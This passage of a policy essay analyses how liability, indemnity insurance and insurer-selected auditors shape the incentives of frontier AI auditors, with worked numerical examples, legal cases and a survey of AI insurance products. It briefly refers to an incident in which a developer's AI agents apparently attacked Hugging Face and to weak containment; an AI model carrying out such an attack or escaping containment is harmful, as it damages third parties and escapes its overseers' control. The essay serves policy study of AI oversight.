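Fines can fill the gap if they are large enough. The accounting firm Prager Metis audited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 with a shortfall of roughly $8 billion in customers' money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the firm of failing to follow auditing standards and of not properly assessing whether it was competent to do the work. The firm settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid a $745,000 fine over the FTX audits, less than 0.01% of the shortfall.

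A fine doesn't have to match the harm to deter an auditor, but this $745,000 fine would still be too small for the auditor in the earlier example. Being honest about a defect cost that auditor an average of $2.4 million in lost business, so the fine alone would not make it report one, even if it were certain to be caught.

### Who can sue the auditor

A developer can sue an auditor for failing to do the work in the contract, but it often has no wish to, for example when all it wanted was a quick approval. If the developer hid a defect, the auditor can usually argue that a wrongdoer can't recover losses from its own deception. Audit contracts also commonly limit what the client can claim, sometimes to the audit fee.

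People outside the contract have more reason to sue but weaker rights. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors who had lost money on a computer company sued its auditor. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Other people can sue over careless false statements if the auditor intended them to rely on its report, but not merely because it could have foreseen that they would. The court feared that one careless report could otherwise expose an auditor to claims far out of proportion to its fault.

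*Bily* concerned financial losses, and courts can be more generous to plaintiffs with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. But she said she had relied on the seal when she bought them, whereas the victims of an AI incident may never have heard of the developer's auditor. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, did not result from the company trusting an audit of OpenAI.

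California's new laws don't solve this problem. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer but doesn't require the auditor to publish it, and people can't rely on a report they have never seen. Under SB 813, breaking one of the law's standards does not by itself make anyone liable. A legislature that wants victims to be able to sue careless auditors would have to write into the law that auditors owe victims a duty of care.

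### When liability makes auditors careful

Lawyers call this kind of duty gatekeeper liability, because it applies to a party that could have prevented harm by withholding its approval. The law professor Reinier Kraakman argued in 1986 that it is worth imposing only if the penalties on wrongdoers are too weak to deter them and the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to stop them. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to prevent it even if the wrongdoer looks for another gatekeeper.

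The last condition is a problem in California. If one auditor refuses to approve a model, the developer can try another or release the model without an audit. Gatekeeper liability would work better in Illinois, where audits are compulsory, though the developer could still try another auditor.

Another law professor, Assaf Hamdani, showed in 2003 how liability can drive away safe clients. Suppose an auditor has ten clients and can't tell which two will cause a disaster. If it owes $50 million for each disaster even when it did careful work, it has to add $10 million to every client's fee. Safe developers may then give up voluntary audits. If five of them leave, the added fee rises to $20 million for each remaining client. An auditor that is liable only for negligence can charge much less, because careful work protects it from liability.

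Even then, the amount the auditor could lose in a claim matters. In the earlier example, the auditor earns a $2 million fee and can do a careful audit for $1.5 million or a quick one for $700,000. Suppose 1% of careful audits and 4% of quick ones lead to a successful claim. The table shows the auditor's average profit for different losses per claim.

| Most the auditor can lose | Profit from a careful audit | Profit from a quick audit | Best choice |
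|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $450,000 | $1.1 million | Quick audit |
| $20 million | $300,000 | $500,000 | Quick audit |
| $40 million | $100,000 | −$300,000 | Careful audit |
| $100 million | −$500,000 | −$2.7 million | Refuse the client |

Careful work becomes the auditor's better choice when liability reaches about $27 million, and the auditor starts refusing clients when it exceeds $50 million. It would first refuse the riskiest developers, which most need an audit. A higher fee raises the upper limit. If the developer paid $3 million, the auditor could accept liability of up to $150 million.

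All this depends on courts being able to recognise careful work. If claims succeeded against 3% of careful audits instead of 1%, no amount of liability would make a careful audit the best choice at a fee of $2 million. The auditor would audit carelessly if the liability were small and refuse the work if it were large. Courts would find it hard to judge AI audits today because there are few agreed standards.

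### The breast-implant case

Clear standards can also protect a certifier that should have checked more thoroughly. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was responsible for checking PIP's quality system under European rules. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and didn't inspect PIP's business records or the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went into liquidation. Because PIP couldn't pay, many women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

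One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read business records. The certifier had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed her claim. But in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that thousands of women had brought.

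The threat of lawsuits evidently didn't lead TÜV Rheinland to do more than the rules were thought to require. The company would have struggled to foresee the legal consequences, since German and French courts came to different conclusions about it and the women waited over a decade for the Paris ruling. The EU later required certifiers to carry out surprise inspections of the makers of such devices. This was probably more useful than the threat of liability alone, because it specified exactly what certifiers had to do. An AI audit standard could similarly require the auditor to inspect some records that the developer didn't choose, and specify which warning signs must lead to a deeper investigation.

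Fewer certifiers qualified under the stricter European rules, and manufacturers complained about long waits and higher fees. It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of lawsuits, because the EU also raised the standards for becoming a certifier.

### How professional indemnity insurance works

Many AI auditors are judgement-proof, meaning they are too poor to pay the damages they could owe. An auditor with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, however much harm it helps to cause. Professional indemnity insurance can help victims by covering claims that the auditor's own work was negligent.

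The policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. The limit may apply to each claim or to all claims in a year, and legal costs often count toward it. If an auditor has a yearly limit of $10 million and spends $2 million defending itself, $8 million is left for everyone who sues it that year. The auditor also pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible.

A policy's exclusions can matter more than its coverage limit. Policies normally exclude deliberate dishonesty, and California law doesn't let insurers cover a customer's wilful acts. Victims may therefore collect from the insurer if the auditor missed a defect, but not if it found the defect and hid it. Many American policies also exclude bodily injury, which could be the main harm from a dangerous AI system.

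Most policies are "claims-made", so the insurer at the time of the claim pays, not the insurer at the time of the audit. If an auditor approves a model in 2027, the model causes harm in 2029, and the victims sue in 2031, the auditor needs a policy in 2031 that still covers its work from 2027. If the auditor closed in 2030, the victims will get nothing from its insurer unless it bought run-off cover, which pays for claims that arrive after a business stops. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep evidence for ten years but doesn't require them to keep insurance.

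### Why insurance can weaken deterrence

Insurance is good for victims but can make auditors less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the auditor with $5 million buys $40 million of cover with a deductible of $500,000, and every auditor pays the same premium. A quick audit saves the auditor $800,000. It also raises the chance of a claim from 1% to 4%, but this adds only $15,000 to the auditor's expected deductible payments.

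The insurer can restore the incentive if it can tell how carefully the auditor works. Ignoring the deductible and the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for $40 million of cover would be $400,000 for a careful audit and $1.6 million for a quick one. The $1.2 million difference is more than the $800,000 the auditor saves by working quickly, so careful work is again more profitable. The economist Steven Shavell reached the same general conclusion, that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it but can weaken care when they can't.

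An auditor's claims record is a poor guide to how careful it is. A careless auditor that does six audits a year has about a 29% chance of going five years without a claim, while a careful one has a 26% chance of at least one claim in that time. An insurer that adjusted premiums only after claims would therefore undercharge some careless auditors and overcharge some careful ones. It would do better to also use back-checks, which produce evidence every year.

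Little is known about what insurance AI auditors can buy. They can apply for ordinary professional indemnity insurance, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. A policy with this exclusion would give an AI auditor almost no protection. Specialist AI policies mostly cover the risks of building or using AI systems, which differ from the risks of auditing them. Limits and prices for cover designed for frontier AI audits don't appear to be public. California could make some of this information easier to find by adding each auditor's limit, deductible and main exclusions to its register.

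### Caps, capital and compulsory cover

A legal cap on liability keeps auditors in the market, but a low cap encourages quick work. In the example, the cap has to be between about $27 million and $50 million. Germany caps financial auditors' liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million when they audit listed companies. Germany removed the cap for gross negligence in those audits after the payments company Wirecard collapsed. AI law could likewise remove the cap for auditors that skip an agreed test.

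Developers might instead offer to pay any claims against their auditors. This would make the auditor depend on the developer even more than a fee does. The SEC does not consider a financial auditor independent if its client agrees to cover the auditor's liability for negligence, and AI regulators should adopt the same rule.

A minimum capital requirement preserves the incentive to be careful by making the auditor risk its own money, but it also excludes small auditors. The $27 million in the example is about twice what METR received in contributions in 2024. A company as large as Accenture could meet the requirement easily, so the rule could replace poor, independent auditors with rich ones that do other business with developers.

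Compulsory insurance is cheaper for small auditors, because they only pay the premium. The EU's AI Act already requires the certifiers that check some high-risk AI systems to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability, but it doesn't set an amount. An American law could require cover up to the liability cap, a deductible large enough to hurt the auditor without bankrupting it, and run-off cover for as long as the auditor must keep its records.

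But compulsory insurance gives insurers a veto over who can be an auditor. If no insurer would sell a nonprofit $30 million of cover at a price it could afford, the nonprofit would have to stop auditing, even if it were the best in the field. The state could provide cover until a market developed, and charge higher premiums to auditors that fail their back-checks.

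## Letting an insurer choose and pay the auditor

A careless auditor usually loses money only if someone proves it was careless, which is hard to do through courts, regulators or back-checks. An insurer that covers the developer has to pay if the developer is liable for harm, whether or not anyone proves the auditor was careless. Some scholars therefore want the insurer, rather than the developer, to choose and pay the auditor.

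### How the proposal works

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, set out a version of this idea in his July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI also published. It has five steps:

1. A legislature requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people their systems harm, and sets a minimum amount.
2. The insurer assesses the developer before offering a policy. It can use its own specialists or hire an independent auditor, who then answers to the insurer.
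3. The insurer bases the premium on what the audit finds, and can refuse to continue the cover unless the developer fixes a problem. It charges more when the evidence is unclear, so a developer can lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine.
4. The policy lasts a year and covers the whole company. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, leads to a new assessment.
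5. If a system causes harm, the insurer pays the claims up to the policy's limit. If the audit missed the danger, the insurer charged too little and loses its own capital.

The developer would get no legal immunity in return, unlike in early drafts of California's SB 813. It would also pay part of each loss itself, so it would still have a reason to be careful. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge which models are safe.

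In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also expect insurers to improve auditors' incentives. They cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK alone, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body, and point out that these firms' potential financial losses aren't proportional to the risks they assess. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would profit if more people shared this view of insurers.

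The developer would still choose its insurer and could drop one whose auditor was strict. But leniency would cost the insurer far more than it costs an auditor. The auditor in the earlier example might overlook a defect to protect a profit of $500,000 a year, and would probably never pay for the harm. An insurer that overlooked the defect might have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, the auditor doesn't bear the insurer's losses. It earns a fee and may still prefer quick work, so its contract needs the same back-checks and penalties as any other auditor's. The advantage of this arrangement is that the insurer has a reason to pay for them.

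### What an accurate audit is worth

Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The other half are careless and have a 5% chance. An insurer that covers all the harm can expect to pay $10 million a year for a careful developer and $50 million for a careless one. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge each developer $30 million a year to break even, ignoring its other costs.

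An audit lets the insurer turn careless developers away or charge them the right price. The insurer saves $20 million for each careless developer the audit identifies. Suppose the careful audit from the earlier example ($1.5 million) identifies 80% of careless developers, the quick one ($700,000) identifies 20%, and neither mistakes a careful developer for a careless one. Since half the applicants are careless, the careful audit saves the insurer an average of $8 million per applicant and the quick one $2 million. The insurer should pay the extra $800,000 for the careful audit because it saves $6 million more.

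These savings shrink in proportion to the policy limit, as the table shows.

| Policy limit | Gain from a careful audit, after its cost | Gain from a quick audit, after its cost | Insurer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6.5 million | $1.3 million | Careful audit |
| $200 million | $100,000 | −$300,000 | Careful audit, but only just |
| $50 million | −$1.1 million | −$600,000 | No audit |

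If the limit is below about $188 million, the insurer does best to skip the audit and charge everyone the average price. A lower limit also gives the developer less reason to be careful. A careless developer that became careful, and could convince its insurer of this, would save up to $40 million a year in premiums with a $1 billion limit, but at most $2 million with a $50 million limit.

A limit far below the possible harm also discourages thorough audits. Suppose an incident would cause $20 billion in harm, but the limit stays at $1 billion. A deeper audit that identified 95% of careless developers would cost an extra $5 million per applicant but save the insurer only another $1.5 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. An insurer that had to cover the whole $20 billion would save another $30 million. Weil accepts that for the most extreme catastrophes, insurers would have no more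 at stake than a paid auditor.

Large policies create another problem because several insurers usually share them. If ten insurers each cover $100 million of the $1 billion, a careful audit saves each insurer only $800,000, about half of what the audit costs. None would buy it alone, although together they would gain $6.5 million after paying for it. One insurer has to commission the audit and charge the others a share of the cost.

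### The plan to insure company accounts

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed something similar after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006) describes a system called financial statement insurance. Companies would stop appointing and paying auditors, and would instead buy insurance that compensated investors for losses caused by misleading accounts.

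The law professor Lawrence Cunningham worked out the details in *Choosing Gatekeepers* (2004). In his version, a company would ask insurers for offers, and each insurer would send an auditor for a preliminary review. Shareholders would then vote on whether to buy the largest amount of cover offered, a smaller amount or none. If they chose insurance, the insurer's auditor would carry out the full audit, and the policy would take effect only if that auditor approved the accounts without reservations.

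The company would also have to publish its premium and how much cover it bought. If one company paid $2 million for $500 million of cover and a similar company paid $10 million for the same amount, investors would know whose accounts the insurer trusted more. Investors can rarely learn this from an ordinary audit opinion, because nearly every large company gets a clean one.

No country adopted the plan. It required changes to American securities law that also fitted each state's insurance laws, and Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cunningham acknowledged a case for waiting to see whether those reforms worked. He also worried about what would happen to financial reporting if a major insurer became insolvent. PropertyCasualty360's *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (2002) conceded that the tension between managers and auditors might make companies more reluctant to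 take risks. But the biggest obstacle was probably that managers had to propose giving up their own influence over the auditor. More than a decade after Enron, *Financial Statements Insurance* (2013) observed that companies still hired and paid their own auditors.

An optional scheme would be even less likely to work for AI. The shareholders who voted on financial statement insurance would have been the people it compensated, but most people an AI system could harm own no shares in the developer and have no vote, which is a good reason to make the insurance compulsory. Cunningham also favoured limiting investors' claims against the company and its auditor to the amount of cover. A similar limit for AI would leave victims of a large incident without full compensation even if the developer had the money to pay them.

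The published premium is worth copying, but a legislature would also have to standardise the deductible and exclusions, since a low premium may only mean that the policy covers very little.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Steam boilers are the best-known success of inspection by insurers. Boiler explosions were a common cause of death in nineteenth-century industry. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because a repair was much cheaper than an explosion. Explosions became far rarer over the following decades. Better steel and state safety codes also helped, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

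The same problem affects other success stories. Trout and colleagues credit insurers with helping to halve injury rates in American industry between 1926 and 1945, and contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile during the twentieth century. But machinery, cars, roads and laws improved at the same time. Their most convincing example is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthesiologists used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find out what was harming patients and develop safer methods. The insurers' main contribution here was information that no single hospital had.

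Directors' and officers' insurance is much less encouraging. It covers a company's managers, and often the company itself, when shareholders sue. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market for their 2010 book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*. They found that insurers considered the quality of a company's governance when setting its premium, but did very little to monitor or improve it afterwards. Managers bought the insurance and didn't want an insurer telling them how to run the company. Baker and Griffith concluded that the insurance weakened the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits.

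Insuring frontier AI has more in common with this market than with insuring boilers. An inspector could see a corroded plate, and boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults mattered. Serious AI incidents are rare, and an insurer would have to judge how well a developer manages risks that nobody fully understands. Developers are also large, sophisticated customers who would resist interference. Even if insurance were compulsory, they could look for the insurer that asked the fewest questions.

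Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), argue more generally that insurers often lack the incentive or ability to regulate their customers' behaviour. One difficulty is that an insurer can't be sure of keeping the benefits of making a client safer. If an insurer pays $5.5 million for a first audit, as in the earlier example, and the developer switches insurers after a year, the competitor benefits from the reduced risk.

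Insurers could avoid this by sharing one audit or jointly owning the testing tools. American car insurers do something similar through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they fund to test cars. A legislature could also require the developer to repay part of the first audit's cost if it switches insurers within, say, three years.

### What AI insurance covers today

AIUC comes closest to combining an audit with insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Its founders are Brandon Wang, early Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, and former METR chief operating officer Rajiv Dattani. By September 2026 it had raised another $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

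AIUC wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. To get a certificate, an agent must go through thousands of simulated attacks and other difficult situations. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, Schellman collects the audit evidence, and the agent has to take new tests every quarter. The standards organisation BSI also audits companies' policies and controls for the certificate.

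In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to roll out a policy based on the standard. The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers use. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. The policy therefore mainly protects businesses against ordinary mistakes, which is very different from insuring OpenAI against an attack by its agents on another company.

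The arrangement also differs from Weil's proposal in who chooses the auditor. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company that wants the certificate has to work with an accredited auditor, so it starts the process itself. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team looks for gaps and then helps the company close them. This probably makes the agents safer, but AIUC then certifies systems it helped repair.

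AIUC also has less at stake in the result than its name suggests. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the managing general agents that dominate specialist AI cover. These firms design and sell policies, but other insurers provide the capital that pays most or all of the claims. An agent that earns a commission on each policy has some reason to approve too many clients. The insurers behind it can respond by delaying part of the commission for several years and reducing it if claims are high.

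Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions. The table lists some of the specialist cover they found.

| Seller | What the product covers | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A seller's guarantee of how well its AI model performs | 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, up to $25 million | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 |
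| Coalition | Costs of responding to deepfakes | December 2025 |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | January 2026 |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |

The Hartford boiler insurer is now called HSB and is part of Munich Re. The comparison relies mostly on insurers' public statements, and Leung and colleagues warn that the policies themselves may cover less than those statements suggest.

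Most AI risk is still in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The share is uncertain, but silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer won't commission an audit of a risk it hasn't noticed.

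Other insurers want to avoid the risk. Rosanes reported in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that, since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude injury, property damage and some other claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies. AIG and several other insurers have filed their own exclusions. A law on compulsory insurance would therefore have to prohibit such exclusions. Otherwise a developer could buy $1 billion of general liability cover and still be uninsured against the harms the law was meant to cover.

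Less is known about frontier developers' insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a single copyright case. Neither company appears to have published its insurance policies, and both may have bought more cover since.

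The largest specialist limit in the table, $50 million, is well below the $188 million at which a careful audit began to pay for itself in the example. Actual thresholds will differ, but compulsory insurance at today's limits might lead to very little auditing. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards and share incident data. A legislature that wants to start earlier could set a lower minimum at first and separately require the insurer to commission an audit.

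### Objections and replies

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few of them. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much data, and that they only need a price they are willing to commit to. Trout and colleagues would use test results instead of past losses, because the technology changes too quickly for old insurance claims to be a good guide. This could work for ordinary mistakes by AI agents, since testers can repeat the same situation thousands of times, but it is less convincing for an incident that has never happened.

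The nuclear example is also less favourable than it looks, because private insurers were willing to insure the new technology but covered only a small part of the possible harm. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, they offered $60 million of cover per reactor. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped the industry's liability at the total.

Correlated losses are a bigger threat to insurers than thin data. Insurance works well when clients' losses are largely independent, but according to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers of AI models. A single defect could cause thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of loss across many clients. Trout and colleagues recommend that, at least for now, insurers exclude AI model failures from the policies of companies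 that use the models.

If insurers follow that advice, more of the cost will fall on the developers' own insurance. Insuring a developer is easier than insuring thousands of its customers, because a single policy with a yearly limit caps the insurer's losses. But victims would have to share that limit. In the earlier example, with $20 billion of harm and $1 billion of cover, they would get five cents on the dollar, plus whatever the developer could pay.

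Developers could share the rest through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Weil suggests a related arrangement in which every frontier developer would owe part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. Each developer would then want its competitors to be careful. But the developers who own a mutual might jointly prefer undemanding audits, so the auditor would need protection from all of them. A mutual should also prevent developers from reading their competitors' audit reports, which would contain trade secrets.

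Competition between insurers may be a greater danger than any lack of expertise. Cunningham recognised that insurers under the earlier plan might hire lenient auditors to attract customers, but he expected insurers to be less prone to leniency than auditors because insurers would have to pay for their mistakes. That is true in the long run, but a developer with a 5% chance of an incident each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one. An insurer that charged too little would look successful during those years, and the managers who approved the policy might collect their bonuses and leave before any claim.

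Regulators can make this less tempting by requiring insurers to hold more capital when they can't show a recent audit. They could also order random back-checks of insurers' audits, which can reveal leniency before anyone suffers harm.

An insurer also has no financial reason to look for harms that nobody can sue for. Suppose a developer's poor security lets thieves copy a model, and criminals use it to harm people two years later. The victims may never learn which model it was, or a court may decide that the developer isn't responsible. The insurer would pay nothing in either case, so it would gain little from an audit of that risk. The same applies to a catastrophe so large that courts stop functioning.

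Weil replies that largely the same precautions protect against insurable and uninsurable harms, and gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, since weak containment could also lead to much worse incidents. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but less clear for evaluations such as testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon, because such testing has little to do with everyday insurance claims.

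He also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. This would give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but it might not affect insurers, because California and some other states don't allow insurance to pay punitive damages. A public body would therefore still have to choose the auditors for the most serious risks, and could pay them from a levy on developers.

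The last objection is that an insurer may ask its auditor to give warnings by telephone and keep the written report vague. The insurer wants to know the truth before an incident, but afterwards it shares the developer's interest in paying as little as possible. A written warning of the danger would help victims win their claims.

Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. For this to work, the auditor should send its full report to the regulator and the insurer at the same time, so that neither the insurer nor the developer can change it after an incident. The law should also cover cases where the developer lied to the auditor. Insurers can often cancel a policy if the customer hid important facts, which gives the developer a strong reason to be honest but could leave victims with nothing. An AI law could avoid this as many compulsory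 motor insurance schemes do, by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from its customer.

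## Finding who could demand extra payment after an incident

An insurer has to pay when a developer's system causes harm, but it can dispute how much it owes while the developer badly needs the money. An incident may also let the auditor, an outside investigator or an employee who knows what went wrong charge more than their help costs them to provide. Whoever sets up an audit should identify these parties beforehand, because the prospect of extra payment changes how people behave long before anything goes wrong.

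### How an incident changes the bargaining

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) contributed much to the theory of hold-up. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, they explain it with the example of a printing press. The press's owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the investment. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching customers. The publisher thus takes almost $2,000 a day that the owner needed to recover its investment.

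After an AI incident, the developer is in the position of the press owner. It has spent heavily on a model that may earn nothing while offline, and it depends on somebody else's knowledge to get the model running again. Whoever has that knowledge gains much leverage only if delay is expensive, few people have the knowledge, and rivals can't acquire it quickly. A developer that can switch its customers to an older model is less vulnerable, because each day of delay costs it less.

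Many firms may compete for a contract, but the winner learns things on the job that the losers don't, which leaves the client dealing with a near-monopolist. The economist Oliver Williamson called this loss of alternatives the "fundamental transformation". He also argued that no contract can cover every event, and that some people will exploit the gaps. Serious incidents are likely to fall into such a gap because they are rare and hard to describe in advance.

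The standard example of hold-up is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM). In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, argued that Fisher used the contract to hold up GM, which bought the whole company in 1926. But Ronald Coase and other economists later examined the historical records and concluded that the hold-up had not happened. The theory can therefore identify who could demand more money, but it does not reliably predict how often people do so.

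### The price of a fast restart

Suppose a regulator suspends a model after an incident and will let the developer restart it only when an auditor confirms the fault is fixed. The suspension costs the developer $3 million a day. The developer's current auditor can clear the restart in 10 days, while a new auditor would need 40.

Hiring the newcomer would keep the developer offline for another 30 days, which would cost it $90 million. If both auditors have the same normal fee, the developer would rather pay its current auditor up to $90 million extra than switch. The auditor would accept any extra payment, so the bargaining range is $90 million. An equal split gives the auditor $45 million. The incident then costs the developer $75 million, made up of that payment and $30 million for the ten days offline, instead of the $120 million it would lose by waiting for the newcomer.

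If the chance of such an incident is 5% a year, the auditor's gain from it would average $2.25 million a year, more than the $1.5 million a careful audit costs in the earlier example. The amount depends heavily on how long a newcomer would take, as the table shows.

| Time a newcomer needs | Bargaining range | Auditor's half | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | $90 million | $45 million | $2.25 million |
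| 20 days | $30 million | $15 million | $750,000 |
| 12 days | $6 million | $3 million | $150,000 |
| 10 days | None | None | None |

Auditors that expect this extra payment will bid below cost to win the contract, as they do when they expect profitable renewals. An auditor could do the $1.5 million audit for free and still average a $750,000 annual gain. Competition therefore returns some of the rent to the developer through cheaper audits, but the developer gets a small discount in quiet years and a huge bill in its worst year. Competition also favours the wrong auditors, because the one that intends to charge the most after an incident can bid the lowest. An auditor that would never exploit a crisis has to charge full price and will probably lose the contract.

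The rent also means that the auditor profits most when prevention fails. With a fee of $2 million, a careful auditor earns $500,000 in a quiet year and $45.5 million in a year with an incident. If a careful audit lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 2%, it also lowers the auditor's expected rent from $2.25 million to $900,000. Careful work then earns the auditor an average of $1.4 million a year, while quick work, which costs $700,000, earns it $3.55 million. The rent therefore increases the advantage of quick work from $800,000 to $2.15 million a year. This can lead an auditor to neglect careful work even if it doesn't hope for an incident.

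It would help if a regulator refused to let the auditor that missed the fault clear the restart, but the refusal would have to be almost certain. In the example, if careful auditors are never excluded, quick work remains more profitable unless the chance of exclusion is above about 96%. Lawsuits and the loss of other clients would lower that threshold. A strict exclusion rule would also make the developer wait 40 days for the newcomer.

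The rent does give the developer more reason to prevent incidents, since each one costs it $75 million instead of $30 million. A $45 million fine would have the same effect without rewarding the auditor. But deep access to a developer's systems makes an auditor harder to replace as well as making the audit better, so a developer that fears a hold-up may limit how much any auditor learns.

### Who else gains leverage

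Five parties, including the auditor that clears the restart, could use an incident to get something extra. The table describes what each can demand and gives a rough guide to American law, which varies by state.

| Who has leverage | What they can demand | From whom | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor whose clearance the developer needs | A very high fee for fast work | The developer | Usually, unless it already owes the work at an agreed price |
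| Auditor or insider with a damaging finding | Money for silence | The developer | No |
| Specialist investigator | A high fee, or broad access and publication rights | The developer or its insurer | Yes, if nobody has fixed the terms |
| Insurer | A smaller settlement | The developer or the victims | Yes if it has a real dispute, but not if it stalls in bad faith |
| Developer | A milder report | The auditor | It can usually refuse renewal, but not hide evidence it must hand over |

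An auditor that has promised to clear a restart for a fixed price breaks its contract if it stops work and asks for more. A court might later cancel the higher price for economic duress, but a developer losing $3 million a day would probably pay first and sue afterwards. California's SB 813 limits independent verification organisations to "reasonable market rates", but that rate is hard to determine when only one organisation can do the work in time. The auditor may also ask for something other than a fee, such as a consulting contract or a promise not to sue it for missing the fault, which could be worth more than any fee to an auditor facing a large negligence claim.

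Selling silence is illegal even when the finding is true. In California, threatening to expose a secret or accuse someone of a crime to get money is extortion. An auditor registered under AB 1405 would also break its duty to describe each deficiency in its report by staying silent. The legal line is less clear for employees. Someone who believes the company dismissed them unfairly can lawfully negotiate compensation, and the company may pay more because it fears what they know. But an agreement generally can't stop them from reporting a violation to the authorities.

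A specialist investigator can lawfully charge whatever a willing client will pay. It could also use its position to insist on private interviews or the right to publish without approval. Those terms would benefit the public, so a rule that removed all of an investigator's leverage after an incident could do harm. A rule should prevent excessive prices while protecting the investigator's right to set terms that make the investigation honest.

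An insurer benefits from delaying payment. Suppose it owes the developer $100 million and could delay for two years by disputing the claim. At 5% interest, it would earn about $10 million. A developer short of cash might accept $85 million immediately rather than wait. California limits this tactic by letting courts award a policyholder more than the insurer originally owed if the insurer withheld payment unreasonably. But the insurer may have a legitimate reason to investigate a claim, especially if an audit suggests that the developer hid a known danger when it bought the policy.

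The developer also keeps a lot of power, because an investigator needs access to its logs and employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, as saying that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outside groups. OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals. When employees are afraid to talk, an investigator depends more on what management chooses to provide. The developer can then ask for milder wording in return for evidence, or hint at future work. American securities law forbids managers of listed companies from improperly influencing their financial auditors, and AI law could copy this rule.

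### Paying to hide the truth or to stop a lie

A developer might pay an auditor to hide a real violation, or because the auditor threatens to report one that never happened. Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (2001) calls the first bribery and the second extortion. Both make people more likely to break the law, but for different reasons.

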